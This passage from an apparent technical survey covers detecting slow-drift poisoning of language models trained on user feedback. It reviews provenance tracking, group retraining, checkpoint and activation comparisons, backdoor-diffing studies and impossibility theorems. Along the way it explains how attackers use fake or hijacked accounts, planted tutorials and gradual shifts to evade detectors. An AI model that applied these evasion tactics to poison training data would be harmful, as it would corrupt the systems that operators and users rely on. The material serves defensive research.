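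Privacy is the harder problem, since the record links a person to everything they typed and how they reacted to the answers. The guidance recommends masking, which replaces sensitive data with realistic substitutes. But if an account gets a new substitute each time, the operator can't tell which votes came from the same account. A better option is to replace the account name with a code computed from the name and a secret key. The same account then always gets the same code, and someone who steals the data without the key can't easily recover the names.

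Deleting data conflicts with keeping a permanent ledger, but the agencies accept that operators may have to delete older material. If the ledger holds only keyed hashes and the content is stored elsewhere, an operator can delete the content and leave the ledger intact. However, an operator who deletes content after 30 days can't investigate an attack that began three months ago by retraining the model with and without the deleted content.

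### Excluding and grouping sources

The simplest use of provenance records is to exclude data from untrusted sources. When an operator bans an account for fraud, it can use the records to find which of the account's votes are still waiting for training and which updates used the others. The operator can drop the waiting votes, but the model keeps what it learned from the rest. Some operators may want to exclude whole categories in advance, such as votes from accounts less than a month old. That loses the votes of honest newcomers, and a patient attacker can wait until the accounts are old enough.

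Grouping accounts requires more judgement. An operator can link accounts that share a payment card, network address, device or sign-up week, then compare how the groups behave. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden surge of top ratings from one region or address range, and for a single customer who supplies most of the bad results for a particular tool. Careful attackers avoid such obvious patterns, so the operator also needs to measure the combined effect of many small contributions.

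### Testing items one at a time

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) presents an attack on spam filters and a defence called "reject on negative impact". The defence trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the message under test, then compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. It repeats this with five random samples and discards the message if it does significant harm on average.

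With a simple threshold, the test caught every attack email stuffed with dictionary words without flagging any ordinary spam. Each attack email reduced the filter's correct verdicts on legitimate mail by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced them by 4.4.

It failed against a more focused attack, in which the attacker uses words from one particular message they want the filter to block, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The bid hasn't arrived yet, so it isn't among the test messages and the damage may not show.

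Slow-drift poisoning usually has the same advantage of a narrow target, and each contribution is also much weaker. A dictionary email was one of 21 training messages and contained tens of thousands of words, whereas a vote is one of thousands and carries a single bit.

Suppose a code editor shows an insecure suggestion 1,000 times in a month. Honest users see it 920 times and accept it 20% of the time. The attacker's 80 accounts each see it once and accept it. The recorded acceptance rate is then 26.4%, which is above the 25% at which showing the suggestion starts to score better than not showing it under Cursor's illustrative reward.

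| Votes the operator leaves out | Recorded acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26.4% |
| One hostile acceptance | 26.3% |
| One honest acceptance | 26.3% |
| 80 votes chosen at random | 26.4%, give or take 0.4 points |
| Half of the hostile acceptances | 23.3% |
| All 80 hostile acceptances | 20.0% |

Leaving out a hostile acceptance has exactly the same effect as leaving out an honest one, so no leave-one-out test can tell them apart, however precise it is. But leaving out the whole hostile group lowers the rate by 6.4 points, about 16 times the typical effect of leaving out 80 random votes.

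This only works if the operator groups the accounts correctly. If the operator groups users by country and the attacker has spread their accounts evenly over 20 equally large countries, each country has four hostile votes out of 50 and an expected rate of 26.4%, so no country stands out. Finding half of the hostile accounts is enough to raise suspicion, but the other half still influence the model.

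The operator also must not group accounts by their votes. Leaving out any 80 acceptances brings the rate down to 20%, even if all of them are honest, so a group of "users who accepted" will always look suspicious. The operator has to link accounts by something else, such as payment details.

### Testing whole groups

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues use records of where data came from to defend against poisoning. They group the training data by source, such as a device or account, and train the model with and without each group. They discard a group if the model does better on a trusted test set when trained without it.

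They compared this with an improved version of reject on negative impact, using simulated devices. In one test, the attacker controlled 20% of the devices and each device contributed ten data points. The classifier was right 50% of the time with no defence, 51% with item-by-item testing and 75% with group testing. A classifier trained only on the clean data reached 90%.

Mistakes about groups do more damage, though, because discarding one honest device removes all its good points at once. With 50 points per device and only 10% of devices under the attacker's control, group testing reduced accuracy from 86% to 83%, while item-by-item testing raised it to 89%. The simulation was also simplified, because hostile devices sent only poison and honest ones sent none.

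The trusted test set is another weak point. *SAGE* (2026) reviews defences that compare new data with verified examples and finds that they typically need 100 to 10,000 such examples. It identifies the main difficulty as the assumption that all of these examples are clean. Last year's telemetry, for instance, may already contain an attacker's votes.

Baracaldo and colleagues also proposed a version for operators who have no trusted data. It sets aside half of each source's data for testing, and when it evaluates a source, it removes that source's data from both the training and test sets. In a small example, removing the poison only from the training data lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the model now disagreed with the poisoned test points. Removing it from both sets raised accuracy to 93%. An attacker with 80 accounts can defeat this precaution if the operator evaluates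 accounts separately, since the other 79 accounts remain in the test data. The researchers assumed independent sources and left collusion to future work.

There is also a theoretical reason to keep sources apart. If an attacker can corrupt 5% of the items in a single dataset, then even in a simple setting no learning algorithm can reliably get its error below 10%, however much data it has. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that this floor disappears if the attacker corrupts fewer than half of the sources and the learner treats each source separately. With $k$ honest sources of $m$ items each, and a share $\alpha$ of corrupted sources, the error exceeds the best possible by at most roughly

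$$2\,s(km) + 6\alpha\,s(m).$$

Here $s(n)$ bounds the gap between the error measured on $n$ items and the true error, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. This version of the bound leaves out the terms that depend on the confidence level. The attacker's part of the bound depends on $m$, the number of items per source, so adding thousands of users with three votes each may not shrink it. Merging all the data before applying a robust training method loses the guarantee.

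Real users don't meet the theorem's conditions very well. The theorem assumes that honest sources all draw from the same distribution, but users' tastes differ. On a topic with ten honest users, an attacker also needs only ten accounts to control half of the sources.

### Testing groups in large models

Baracaldo and colleagues' method retrains the model for every source, which is infeasible for a language model with millions of users. *GUDA* (2026), which studies image generators, treats retraining without a group of training data as the best reference method, but approximates it by making the finished model unlearn that group. Other methods use gradients to estimate how much each training item contributed to an output. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used such estimates to detect biased labellers in preference data, a task close to finding hostile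 voters.

Some of these estimates work worst when many items share responsibility. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When a fact came from a single document, a method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When a fact came from 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. A slow attack similarly spreads its influence across many items.

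The researchers traced much of the problem to averaging over whole documents, when only a few words in each express the fact. The share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods when the researchers counted only the highest-scoring words and stopped discounting words the model predicts confidently. Keyword search also did well because the invented facts had distinctive names. An operator who notices an odd preference for some library might therefore start by searching the telemetry for its name and checking who sent the matching records.

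For a handful of suspicious groups, actual retraining may be practical. For each group, the operator can go back to an old checkpoint and repeat the updates since then without that group's records. Repeating only one update would show almost nothing, since a slow attacker moves the model very little each time. For a model like Composer, even the full rerun is an approximation. The later records are reactions to checkpoints that the attacker had already influenced, so they would have been different without the attack.

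### Fake accounts, borrowed accounts and honest carriers

Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. An attacker who guesses how the operator links accounts can open them on different days, with different cards and network addresses, but this takes time and money. Eighty accounts with $20 monthly subscriptions cost $4,800 over three months, whereas free accounts cost almost nothing. Provenance is therefore much more informative about paying customers than about anonymous visitors.

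Hijacked accounts are harder to spot because they have a genuine history. Testing the whole account mixes years of honest votes with a few weeks of hostile ones. Splitting the account's record wherever a new device or password appears may separate the two. But when a real user takes money to vote a certain way, there is no change of device or password to split on.

The NSA describes a related problem in datasets made up of lists of web addresses. When a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content, and sometimes $60 is enough for an effective attack. A hash of the original content exposes the swap because the content should have stayed the same. This check doesn't work for user votes because each vote is new and the operator has no earlier copy to compare it with.

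Sometimes the person correctly recorded as the source is honest and has only passed on an attacker's text. For example, hundreds of programmers may paste insecure code from a planted tutorial and then accept similar suggestions. Their accounts are real and unrelated, so grouping the data by account doesn't reveal the attack. Grouping by web page may reveal the tutorial if the operator has recorded where outside text came from. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the address and a hash of every passage that a model retrieves, which would help with pages the model reads itself. The operator can't trace the code any further back when a user retypes it or finds it on a site that copied it from elsewhere.

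### Checking claims against sources

An operator can check whether a trusted source confirms a claim, instead of checking who made it. Metales and Grabenheinrich tried this in their experiment on learning facts from users' claims. They first added a check that held back any claim to which the original model gave a much lower probability than its own answer. The check stopped most lies about known facts, but together with a judge it also blocked about three quarters of the legitimate updates, since true news and lies both contradict what the model learned earlier. They then let held-back claims through without the judge's approval if a trusted source stated the same thing.

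When sources were available for half of the claims, the model learned 62% of the legitimate updates, up from 24%. No lie could enter by this route, because the researchers had given no lie a matching source. They then let the attacker plant sources for some of the lies about known facts. The simulated judge in these runs was right 90% of the time.

| System | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|
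| Judge alone | 41 |
| With evidence route, no planted sources | 23 |
| With evidence route, sources planted for 10% of lies about known facts | 35 |
| With evidence route, sources planted for 30% of lies about known facts | 65 |

At 30%, the model treated 29% of the lies about known facts as true, compared with 8% when no sources were planted. A planted source did so much harm because it let a lie bypass a judge that would probably have rejected it. An assistant that checks claims against a wiki its own users can edit would have this weakness.

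Outdated sources were less dangerous. When 30% of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, the model learned no lies, but the share of updates it learned fell from 63% to 48%.

Even a perfect provenance record establishes only who sent the data. The NSA notes that content credentials, which are signed records of where an image or other file came from and how people edited it, don't show whether the content is true. They also don't show the sender's intent. Eighty accounts that open in the same week on the same network and all accept the same insecure suggestion may belong to an attacker, or to a programming class whose teacher recommended it.

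## Comparing checkpoints

Provenance records may show that eighty accounts pushed the same insecure suggestion, but not whether the model now makes that suggestion more often. To find out, the operator has to compare the checkpoints' parameters, answers or activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output). Subtracting one checkpoint's parameters from the other's captures the size and direction of every change, but it is hard to tell from billions of numbers what a change does. Comparing answers to the same prompts measures what users will get, though only for prompts that somebody thought to include. Comparing activations on the same text can reveal a change that rarely shows up in answers, but activations take some interpretation.

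Old checkpoints have one advantage over old data, because an operator can run a new test on a checkpoint from last spring but cannot go back and collect telemetry that wasn't recorded then.

### The previous checkpoint or a fixed reference

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model gets 90% of them right. The standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

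or 0.95 percentage points. An update that costs half a point is therefore invisible in a comparison with the previous checkpoint. Twenty such updates, which take just over four days on a five-hour cycle, cost ten points. Against a fixed reference checkpoint, that is more than six times the standard error of the difference. In fact, the operator could notice the decline after about six updates.

Both checkpoints should answer the same questions, because much of the noise comes from which questions are in the test, and that part cancels. If only 2% of the questions are answered correctly by one checkpoint and incorrectly by the other, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.3 points to 0.45. To catch a half-point loss in a single update four times out of five, with a 5% false alarm rate, the operator would need about 58,000 questions per checkpoint if each got its own set, but only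 about 6,300 if they shared one. A test of that size may be practical, but an attacker who halves the loss per update quadruples the number of questions needed, so a patient attacker can evade comparisons of consecutive checkpoints by slowing down.

But a fixed reference, like a fixed baseline for incoming data, also picks up every legitimate change. Suppose each legitimate update moves some measure up or down by half a point at random, and the attacker adds 0.05 points every time. After 100 updates, the legitimate changes typically add up to 5 points in either direction, and the attacker's also add up to 5. After 400 updates, or twelve weeks, the legitimate changes typically total 10 points and the attacker's total 20. Legitimate change often has a steady direction too, and then waiting longer doesn't separate it from the attack.

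The operator can reduce this problem by correcting the test instead of replacing the reference. When a library retires a function, the reference checkpoint gives an outdated answer, and the operator can change the expected answer to that one question after checking the library's documentation. Switching to a newer reference would also accept every other change since the old one, including any that nobody has reviewed. The safest reference is the last checkpoint before training on telemetry began, because users could not yet have influenced it through their feedback.

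### Tests that miss a narrow change

A good reference doesn't help if the test covers the wrong things. Metales and Grabenheinrich had this problem in their experiment on learning facts from users' claims. A simulated judge first screened the claims, of which 30% were lies. They also added a regression test, which checks whether an update has damaged something the model could already do. After each chunk of claims, the test measured how strongly the model still preferred the true answer to a false one on up to 200 known facts, using the original model as the reference. If this preference had weakened clearly more than it does in clean training, the system restored the adapter from before that chunk.

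| Accuracy of the judge | Chunks undone, of about 70 | Lies among learned claims, with test | Lies among learned claims, without test | New facts learned, with test | New facts learned, without test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26 | 22.0% | 22.2% | 46% | 60% |
| 70% | 38 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 15 | 10.2% | 9.8% | 63% | 71% |
| 90% | 2 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 79% | 80% |

The test made the model learn less, but not more selectively. With the 70% judge, the share of lies the model absorbed fell from 31% to 20%, but every chunk the system undid also contained true claims. Metales and Grabenheinrich meant this to be the main safety check, and they point out that a smaller learning rate would have had the same effect. Their explanation is that a lie about one fact barely changes the model's answers about unrelated facts, and all the test facts were unrelated. They suggest that questions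 close to each incoming claim might work better, but did not try them.

A detector that covers the attacked behaviour may still miss the attack if it averages over too many other things. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* tested a detector from earlier work that uses 100 fixed pairs of a harmful request and an answer that complies with it. The detector measures the perplexity of each answer, which is high when the answer is improbable under the model. If training makes the model more likely to comply, perplexity should fall. The detector divides the average fall across the pairs by the standard deviation of the falls, and raises an alarm when the result exceeds 0.770.

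When the researchers compared the adapter at the start and end of each session, the detector flagged none of the 100 attacks, including the 73 that had succeeded. They then scored every update separately and took the highest score in the session. This flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of 400 harmless conversations. After they recalibrated the threshold to allow at most 2% false alarms, the detector flagged nothing. With a 5% limit, it caught six of 50 attacks it had not been calibrated on and wrongly flagged five of 200 harmless conversations.

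The formula shows why a narrow attack escapes detection. Suppose training lowers the perplexity of one answer by $x$ and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average fall is $x/100$ and the standard deviation is $x/10$, so the score is 0.1 whatever the value of $x$. An equal fall would have to affect at least 38 of the 100 pairs to set off the alarm. The attacks and the reference pairs came from the same public set of harmful behaviours, so one of the pairs probably did concern the request under attack, but a fall on that pair alone could not set off the alarm. The largest fall on any single pair would be a more sensitive statistic for this kind of attack, but also noisier.

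BaFFLe, a defence for federated learning that Andreina and colleagues published in 2021, looks at a classifier's error rate for each class instead of its overall error rate. This is an improvement because a sharp change in one small class barely moves the overall rate, as with ratings on a small topic. BaFFLe compares how the per-class rates changed in the latest round with how they changed between earlier accepted models, and treats an unusual pattern as a sign of poisoning. A language model has no fixed classes, but topics can take their place. BaFFLe is weak against slow drift because it compares recent models, so an attacker who keeps each round's change within the usual range never produces an unusual pattern.

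### What the size of an update shows

Comparing parameters requires no test questions. The simplest measurement is the size of an update, which is the distance between two consecutive checkpoints. Hu and Duan (2026) point out in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* that a large update may mean either that the new data are poisoned or that clean data are correcting a model that earlier poison had shifted.

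A model with one parameter is enough to show the problem and their solution. As in the moving average used to estimate exposure, let

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \eta\,(y_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is the value that the data from round $t$ would give on their own. Suppose honest data give 0, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the attacker poisons only round 2.

| Round | $y_t$ | Parameter $w_t$ | Update $u_t = w_t - w_{t-1}$ | $u_t - 0.5\,u_{t-1}$ |
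|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (poisoned) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0 |

Rounds 3 to 5 are honest, but their updates are still large because the model is recovering. The last column subtracts half of the previous update, and it returns to zero by round 4. This works because, in general,

$$u_t - (1-\eta)\,u_{t-1} = \eta\,(y_t - y_{t-1}).$$

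The older checkpoint $w_{t-2}$ appears in both updates and cancels, so only the data from the last two rounds affect the score. Hu and Duan do the same for models with many parameters, using matrices in place of $1-\eta$. They calculate these matrices from the curvature of the loss, which takes a lot of computation for a large network, so they also use an approximation. The score doesn't distinguish between poisoning in one round and poisoning in the other, so their algorithm discards both.

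The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes of photographs. Each dataset was split into 100 rounds of 500 images, and ten randomly chosen rounds were poisoned. The detector raised an alarm when the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. It found all ten poisoned rounds in both datasets. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy looked stable throughout and did not reveal the attack.

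These were large, crude attacks. On CIFAR-100, for example, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that describe an image. If an attacker shifts every round's data by the same amount, the shift appears in both $y_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ in the formula above and cancels, just like the history. The score would react only to the first poisoned round, and an attacker who builds up the shift gradually could avoid even that reaction.

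The theory has the same gap. For linear models, Hu and Duan prove that the final error is at most proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned rounds and $T$ is the total number of rounds. If $K$ stays fixed, the bound falls towards zero as training continues. But if the attacker poisons a tenth of all rounds, $K^2/T$ equals $T/100$, which grows without limit, so the bound provides no useful guarantee. Hu and Duan also prove that no method of this type can guarantee success against steady shifts.

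The direction of the updates is more informative about a slow attack than their size. Suppose every update has length 1, with a component of 0.05 in the attacker's direction and the rest random. Any two updates look almost unrelated, but after 1,000 updates the model has moved 50 units in the attacker's direction, while the random parts add up to only about 32. Comparing the model with a fixed reference would reveal a clear overall direction. But honest training also moves the model in consistent directions, so the operator needs to know what the direction means.

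### Reading a change from the model's internals

A simple comparison of a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can often show what it was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words. To exaggerate the change, they also added the averages to the model's activations while it was writing. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes produced words such as "culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with baking.

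The researchers gave this information to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about the activations did so for 39%.

In one test with an older reference, the model from before its chat training, the agent did about equally well, even though the difference included everything the model had learned from that training. This is encouraging for anyone using an old reference checkpoint, because a broad legitimate change did not hide a narrow one.

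All these models had finished their training on a single narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every ten on the subject, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower, where 2 is the grade for naming the broad subject. The models usually still learned the false facts, though sometimes less thoroughly. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Slow-drift poison may make up less than 1% of the telemetry, so averages over random text will probably not reveal it. Averages over text about one sensitive topic might work better, because poison can make up a much larger share of the telemetry on that topic, but they did not test this.

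In a later study, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods based on parameters, activations and outputs on the same models. They planted five backdoors in a model with four billion parameters. One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each method produced ranked lists of words associated with the change, and did well if a word describing the backdoor came near the top.

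To get words from parameters, they took the difference between two versions of a weight matrix and split it into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern of internal activity, $u_i$ is what the changed matrix adds when that pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The researchers estimated how the rest of the network would transform the strongest $u_i$ and used this to translate them into words. With the best such estimate, the first ten words included a relevant one in 11 of 12 settings.

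The output comparison used *Diff Mining* (2026), which involves looking for words whose scores rise on unrelated text even when the model's answers look the same. On the basic backdoors, it worked as well as any other method. But when training also penalised the model for departing from its normal behaviour on inputs without the trigger, the traces in outputs and activations largely disappeared, while the best parameter comparison was mostly unaffected. Other modifications hid the backdoor from the parameter comparison but not from the output and activation comparisons, so no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

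Someone who can only send telemetry can't add a penalty to the training or rearrange the weights, so these evasions matter more for malicious insiders. But honest telemetry might have a similar effect to the penalty, because it keeps training the model to respond normally to ordinary requests. If so, comparing parameters could be the best option for detecting slow-drift poisoning too. This is a guess, because the poisoned examples made up half of the training data for one backdoor and a fifth for another. The score also relies on knowing which word to look for, and an operator would have to read through the lists without knowing it.

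Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches for the trigger instead of the hidden behaviour, and it ranked the trigger just as high in the control models. The method was therefore detecting that a model had been trained on prompts containing the trigger, not that it had a backdoor. An operator should likewise run any such method on several ordinary updates first, to see what it reports when nothing is wrong.

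The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is generally difficult to attribute a change to the right cause with these methods. Activations depend on the input as well as the model, so the activations of this week's checkpoint on this week's requests will differ from those of last month's checkpoint on last month's requests even if the model hasn't changed. Running both checkpoints on both sets of requests separates the two effects. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that its method isolates the effects of narrow fine-tuning without false positives. But in its comparison with rival methods, a "false positive" means that a method found no feature that controls the behaviour, which is closer to a missed detection than to a false alarm.

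An operator who knows which trait to worry about can compare checkpoints more directly. The method is to find a direction in the activations that separates answers showing the trait from answers that don't, then track how far each checkpoint moves along it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind, which Nghiem and colleagues built on four kinds of fine-tuning data and tested on three others. In those tests it separated harmful from harmless training almost perfectly. But it detected significant drift at about the same point as the model's answers became measurably worse, so it offered little early warning. The same paper cites another detector, CANARY, whose developer claims that harmful data leave no visible trace in the outputs when they make up less than 7.5% of the training set. If that holds more widely, internal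 comparisons could catch some poisoning that behavioural tests miss.

### Training models in parallel

An operator without a trusted old checkpoint could compare models trained side by side. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) proposes this for federated learning. The server trains several copies of a model, each on updates from a different random sample of devices. If one copy diverges from the others, the server investigates the devices that contributed to it.

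They support the idea with a theorem about two copies that start out identical and each average $n$ updates. A share $p$ of the devices is hostile and adds a fixed bias $b$ to its updates. If honest and hostile updates vary equally, with total variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance between the copies after one round is

$$\frac{2\eta^2}{n}\left[\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,\lVert b\rVert^2\right].$$

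The attack adds the second term because one copy happens to receive more hostile updates than the other. But on average the attack shifts both copies by the same amount, $\eta p b$, so the shift cancels in the comparison.

This is a serious problem for slow drift. If nothing pulls the models back, the shared shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the distance the poison creates between the copies grows only with the square root of that number. With a 5% poison share and 1,000 updates per copy in each round, the shared shift after 100 rounds is about fifty times that distance.

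Behfar and Mortier found the same in experiments that simulated 100 devices. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked case a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was between about 0.65 and 0.9 for backdoor attacks, depending on the conditions, but only 0.3 to 0.45 for slow-drift attacks, which is worse than guessing. This is possibly because the hostile updates were more alike than the honest ones. The full theorem allows for poisoning that brings the copies closer together. The results were also erratic. In one run with three copies, a slow-drift attack caused a huge divergence and the system quarantined two of the copies. The training data consisted of a small pool of sentence openings, so the exact values may not carry over to a real product.

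Random sampling is the weak point because it spreads the attacker's data evenly over all the copies. An operator with good provenance records could instead divide the telemetry by source, for example by training one copy on data from long-standing paying customers and another on data from new free accounts. An attacker who uses only new free accounts would then affect just one copy. But the two groups may have different habits, so the operator would need to know how much such copies normally differ.

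### Writing questions that cover the attack

Behavioural tests are still the most practical tool, as long as they cover the behaviour under attack. Suppose an operator has 200 questions on each of 50 topics, and the model's rate of insecure answers on one topic rises from 5% to 15% between checkpoints. The average over all 10,000 questions changes by 0.2 points, which is less than its standard error. On that topic alone, the change is more than three times the standard error. With 50 topics and an alarm threshold of three standard errors, chance will cause a false alarm in roughly one checkpoint comparison in seven. Repeating the test with new questions on the topic will rule out most of these false alarms.

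The topics should be those where an attacker could reach a high local poison share and a wrong answer would do serious harm, such as security settings in little-used libraries. The models that learned lies often failed to repeat them when a question was reworded, so each topic needs several phrasings, including some taken from real requests. The operator should keep the questions secret, because an attacker who knows them can pick a different target.

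Comparing checkpoints' probabilities gives more information per question than comparing their sampled answers. Suppose the chance that a model picks an insecure setting rises from 1% to 3%. To detect that reliably from sampled answers, the operator would need about 770 from each checkpoint. But if the operator knows where in the code the setting's name will appear, they can read each checkpoint's probability for the insecure option there, without sampling noise. This works well for defaults in code and less well for opinions, which a model can express in many ways.

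No list of topics will be complete. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard evaluations test only what their designers had in mind and so miss unexpected changes between versions of a model. The paper studies methods that search for differences without a list. In one, a language model describes the systematic differences between two models' behaviour in plain words. An improved version of this method did about as well as one based on internal features, and usually found more general differences. An operator could run such a search on a broad sample of real requests and turn anything worrying into new questions to put to both the current model and the reference checkpoint. Somebody would have to review everything the search finds, and on a healthy model nearly all of it will be legitimate change.

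## Deciding whether a drift is malicious

When a comparison of checkpoints shows a change, the operator still has to find out whether somebody caused it on purpose. Two theorems from 2026 describe cases where no analysis of the data can determine this.

### When poisoned data look like the truth

Hu and Duan studied learners that fit each new round of data with a penalty for moving away from the previous model. If an attacker poisons a constant fraction of the rounds by shifting their data, then for some problems no choice of penalty guarantees that the model reaches the right answer.

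The proof needs only one parameter. Let $w^*$ be its right value, $w_t$ the model's value after round $t$, and $c_t$ the weight, between 0 and 1, that the update gives to the old model. The attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to the data in every round. The expected error $m_t = E[w_t - w^*]$ then follows

$$m_t = c_t\,m_{t-1} + (1-c_t)\,\Delta,$$

and after $T$ rounds it is

$$m_T = \Delta + (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T)(m_0 - \Delta).$$

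If the product of the weights shrinks to zero, the error tends to $\Delta$ and the model converges to the attacker's target. Otherwise, part of the model's starting error remains forever, even without an attack. So any of these learners that can remove its starting error by learning from data will also learn the error an attacker puts in that data.

The poisoned data in this example are identical to the honest data we would see if the right value were $w^* + \Delta$, so no analysis of these data alone can show whether the drift is malicious.

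The theorem shows only that hard cases exist, and its proof uses an extreme one in which the attacker controls all the data in every round. If the attacker instead poisoned a random tenth of the rounds, a learner with fixed weights would settle at about $0.1\Delta$. A learner that took the median of many rounds would hardly move, but it would also ignore a real change that affected only a tenth of them. The learners in the theorem also have no provenance records, no trusted examples and nobody to ask.

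The steady direction of the shift makes this attack so hard to resist. Hu and Duan prove that, for linear models and under some further assumptions, the error still shrinks to zero if the attacker's contributions are limited in size and have no consistent direction. An attacker who votes for the same insecure suggestion every week doesn't meet the second condition, because every vote pushes in the same direction.

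### How well an attacker can imitate a real change

Few attackers can imitate honest data perfectly, so it helps to know how a defender's errors depend on the quality of the imitation. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) worked this out in *CAPTURE* for an assistant that keeps notes about its user. Suppose the notes record that the user likes detailed technical explanations, and six weeks later a sentence turns up asking for short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only for one kind of meeting, or may have been sarcastic. An attacker may also have hidden the sentence in a document the assistant read.

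A simple filter might consider only how long ago something last confirmed the old preference and which channel the new claim came through. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between genuine changes and attacks on these two features. This is the largest amount by which the share of genuine changes in any category can exceed the share of attacks in it. Whatever categories the filter accepts, it can't accept genuine changes at a rate more than $\delta$ above the rate for attacks. It follows that

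$$\text{false acceptances} + \text{false rejections} \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the first term is the share of attacks that the filter accepts and the second is the share of genuine changes that it rejects. Since the attacker chooses the attack, the $\delta$ that matters is whatever remains after the best imitation. If that is 0.2, a filter that rejects 10% of genuine changes has to accept at least 70% of attacks. To keep attacks down to 5%, it would have to reject at least 75% of genuine changes.

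The proof does not depend on these two features or on the assistant's notes, so the same inequality holds for any evidence a decision can draw on, including acceptance rates, account ages and checkpoint comparisons. An attacker lowers $\delta$ by opening accounts over several months and voting at a normal pace. An operator can raise it by recording evidence that is hard to fake.

Hossain and colleagues also measured how close a working filter comes to the bound. They matched 480 attacks with 480 genuine changes on the same topic and at the same point in the conversation. The distance between the two groups was 0.335, so the error rates had to add up to at least 66.5%. A provenance filter, which accepted only claims from the user's own channel, let through 20.8% of the attacks and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes. Those rates add up to the minimum, so no rule based on the same two features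 could have had a lower total in this sample.

### What history and questions add

The best argument that defenders can do better is that two features provide very little evidence. Two claims may arrive through the same channel after the same number of days, but one may contradict a preference the user has already revised twice, and the other a preference that has been stable for months. When Hossain and colleagues trained a classifier on the full history, its error rates added up to about 33%, half the filter's total. However, the classifier had trained on attacks of the same kind, so this figure applies to a known attacker.

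Asking the user avoids the bound because the answer is new information. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, asking a question has a loss of $\kappa$, and the user's answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Then asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong decision without asking exceeds $\kappa + \varepsilon$. In the researchers' simulation, answers were right 92% of the time and asking had a loss of about 0.09, so asking was worthwhile when the chance of error exceeded 17%. This threshold is approximate because the researchers measured the loss from asking on a slightly different scale.

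The argument assumes that the attacker can't influence the answer, which is reasonable when an outsider plants a false note about someone. In slow-drift poisoning, the attacker is one of the users, so an operator who asks the users behind a change about it may be asking the attacker.

CAPTURE, the system that Hossain and colleagues built, uses both history and questions. A small trained model reads the history and chooses one of six actions: keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the change to one context, revise the belief, put the claim in quarantine, or ask. A quarantined claim doesn't affect the assistant's answers, and the system drops it after two weeks unless something confirms it. The researchers tested CAPTURE on 480 simulated episodes with 192 attacks and 132 genuine changes, and compared it with the provenance filter.

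| | Provenance filter | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine changes followed | 74.1% | 83.5% |
| Successful attacks, standard set | 20.0% | 11.5% |
| Successful attacks, user pastes in the attacker's text | 43.6% | 17.5% |
| Successful attacks, written by outside testers | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| Successful attacks, attacker adapts to CAPTURE | 22.1% | 24.7% |

CAPTURE's gains were largest where users had unknowingly pasted in an attacker's text. The provenance filter accepted the claims in that text because they came from an honest person. An operator faces the same problem when programmers pass on code from a planted tutorial.

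The adaptive attacker had the published weights, so it could test 32 rewordings of each claim on a private copy of the system and send the one the copy was most likely to accept. This more than doubled the success rate against CAPTURE but barely affected the provenance filter, since rewording a claim doesn't change the channel it comes through. The remaining gap of 2.6 points between the two systems could easily be chance, so CAPTURE lost its security advantage, though it still followed more genuine changes. Keeping a detector private makes this kind of testing harder, but an attacker who can see how each new checkpoint behaves may slowly work out what the detector accepts.

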